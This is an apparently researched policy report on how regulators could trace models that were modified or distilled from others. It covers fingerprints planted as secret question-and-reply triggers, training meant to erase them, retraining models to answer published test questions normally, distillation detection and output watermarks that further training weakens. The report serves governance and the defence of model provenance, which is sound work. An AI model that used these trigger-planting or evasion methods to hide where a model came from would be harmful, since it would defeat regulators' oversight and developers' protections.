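A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give unusual replies to secret questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a scheme with 1,024 question-and-reply pairs, including the reply "Deutsch" to a question about Germany's official language. An unrelated model would be unlikely to give many of these replies, and anyone who knows the pairs can test a model through an API. The paper's own method instead puts a statistical pattern into one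 kind of output, such as French text.

Fine-tuning and merging can weaken a fingerprint. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes training designed to erase planted replies while preserving the model's abilities. Distillation would not normally pass the planted replies to the student model, because the student's maker is unlikely to ask the secret questions that trigger them. A developer cannot add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

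If a regulator publishes the test questions to justify a decision, modifiers can train their models to answer them normally. An independent laboratory could keep the questions secret and run the test, but the accused firm would then have to trust the laboratory.

### Detecting a teacher

Comparing weights does not reveal distillation on its own. In Ritch's measurements, distilled students were as far from their teachers as unrelated models were.

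Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for the teacher by comparing a student with an earlier version of itself. They measure how well each version predicts the answers of several possible teachers, using the loss, which is lower when the prediction is better:

score = earlier version's loss − student's loss

Suppose the student's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.4 on teacher A's answers and from 1.4 to 1.2 on teacher B's. The student's loss is still lower on B's answers, but A is the more likely teacher because its score, the drop in loss, is 0.6, compared with 0.2 for B.

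In experiments with 19 students and four candidate teachers, this method always identified the right teacher. A test that used only the finished student's predictions never identified two of the three actual teachers. The method requires the models' probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student, and Rawat and colleagues studied only students with a single teacher in the last stage of training. A company that mixes answers from several models would be harder to investigate.

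A developer can also watermark its model's answers, using a secret key to influence the random choice between suitable words. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up the pattern. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) compare the suspect model's answers with text produced under the real key and under many decoy keys. With 999 decoys, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first by chance alone. At that error rate, they detected 79 per cent of students with the easiest watermark setting and 45 per cent with the hardest.

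Quantisation, pruning (removing parts of the model) and reinforcement learning did not defeat the test. Further training on text without the watermark weakened it, but the pattern remained detectable in the weights. Watermarks can also reduce the quality of a model's answers. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) try to limit this loss by choosing the words that a student model will learn from most strongly.

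Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, which is too late to help trace the unauthorised distillation it alleged in February. A watermark match would not establish wrongdoing, because the student model's developer may have bought Claude's answers from someone else or collected them from the web without knowing where they came from.

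### What could prove how much compute a modifier used?

To apply the one-third test, a regulator needs to know both which model was modified and how much compute the modification used. None of these methods measures that compute.

Comparing weights comes closest to measuring the size of a training run. In one model's training run, Ritch found that the square of the distance between versions closely tracked the total learning rate (the sum of the training step sizes). But if two firms each train for 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, one with 1 million tokens per step and the other with 4 million, the second uses four times as much compute for the same total learning rate. Merging can also move the weights a long way with almost no compute. Matching answers, fingerprints and watermarks are even less useful for measuring the size of a training run.

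A regulator therefore has to rely on documents. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that 65 per cent of model cards in a random sample of popular fine-tuned models listed training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Among the 100 most downloaded, only 34 per cent did. These settings help with an estimate, but the regulator also needs the number of tokens and the number of passes through the data.

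The same paper proposes adding a recipe card to each model card. The recipe card would list the base model, training data, procedure and software, and the number of times the developer ran the training, including discarded runs. It is meant to show how often the recipe fails, but it would also help to estimate compute. If the software firm's card listed five runs of 1 billion tokens each on a model with 70 billion weights, the runs would have taken about 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP in total. The Commission does not count failed experiments, so normally only the run that produced the released model would count.

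A recipe card is still the modifier's own account of how the model was made. Cloud bills and training logs would be better evidence, and a regulator could rerun a small modification to see whether the recipe produces a similar model. Rerunning a modification near the one-third threshold would be far too expensive.

Hacker and Holweg recommend a public database, which would be useful for tracing only if each entry named the modifier, the exact parent version and the compute used. Each entry could also include a sample of the model's weights, so that a regulator could check the declared parent without storing the whole model. Bin Adil and Aamir's samples are about 1.5 megabytes each, so samples of all 3.3 million models on Hugging Face would take up about 5 terabytes.

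Such a register would be easier to start for new models than for old ones. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that AI bills of materials, which would list everything that went into a model, will remain theoretical until someone can recover the missing records. Those lists could be long. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 upstream items behind Olmo 3 Instruct alone, some of them eight steps away. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), about a third of model producers and just over a quarter of model users named the lack of a standard file format for lineage as a barrier.

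### Whom could a regulator reach?

A named company that sells its modified model is the easiest for a regulator to reach, because it has contracts, cloud bills and staff who know what happened, and it wants to keep selling. If a business only uses the model, the regulator can at least ask who supplied it, but the business may know only what is in the model card.

Hosting platforms could do much of the tracing. Hugging Face could require uploaders to name a parent model and then check the answer against the weights. At Ritch's prices, checking 2,400 new models a day would cost about $70 in computing time, even if each had 8 billion weights. The platform would spend far more on handling disputes, and some uploaders would move to a site that did not check.

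A regulator may be unable to identify or fine an anonymous uploader. It can ask the platform for account details and have the file removed, but other people may already have copies.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, in force since 2 August 2026, work best against a named company. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. With access to the modified model, the Commission could run the tests described above, and it could ask the original developer how much compute was used to train the original model.

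The Commission's powers to obtain records are aimed mainly at providers, and a modifier becomes a provider only if its changes are large enough. The Commission may need the modifier's training records to determine whether they are, but the modifier can argue that it is not a provider and does not have to hand them over. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring anyone who markets a modified model to keep basic records of its parent model and training compute, whether or not they count as a provider.

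So far, the Commission does not appear to have publicly used its new powers against a company for modifying someone else's model, or against a platform for hosting a derivative.
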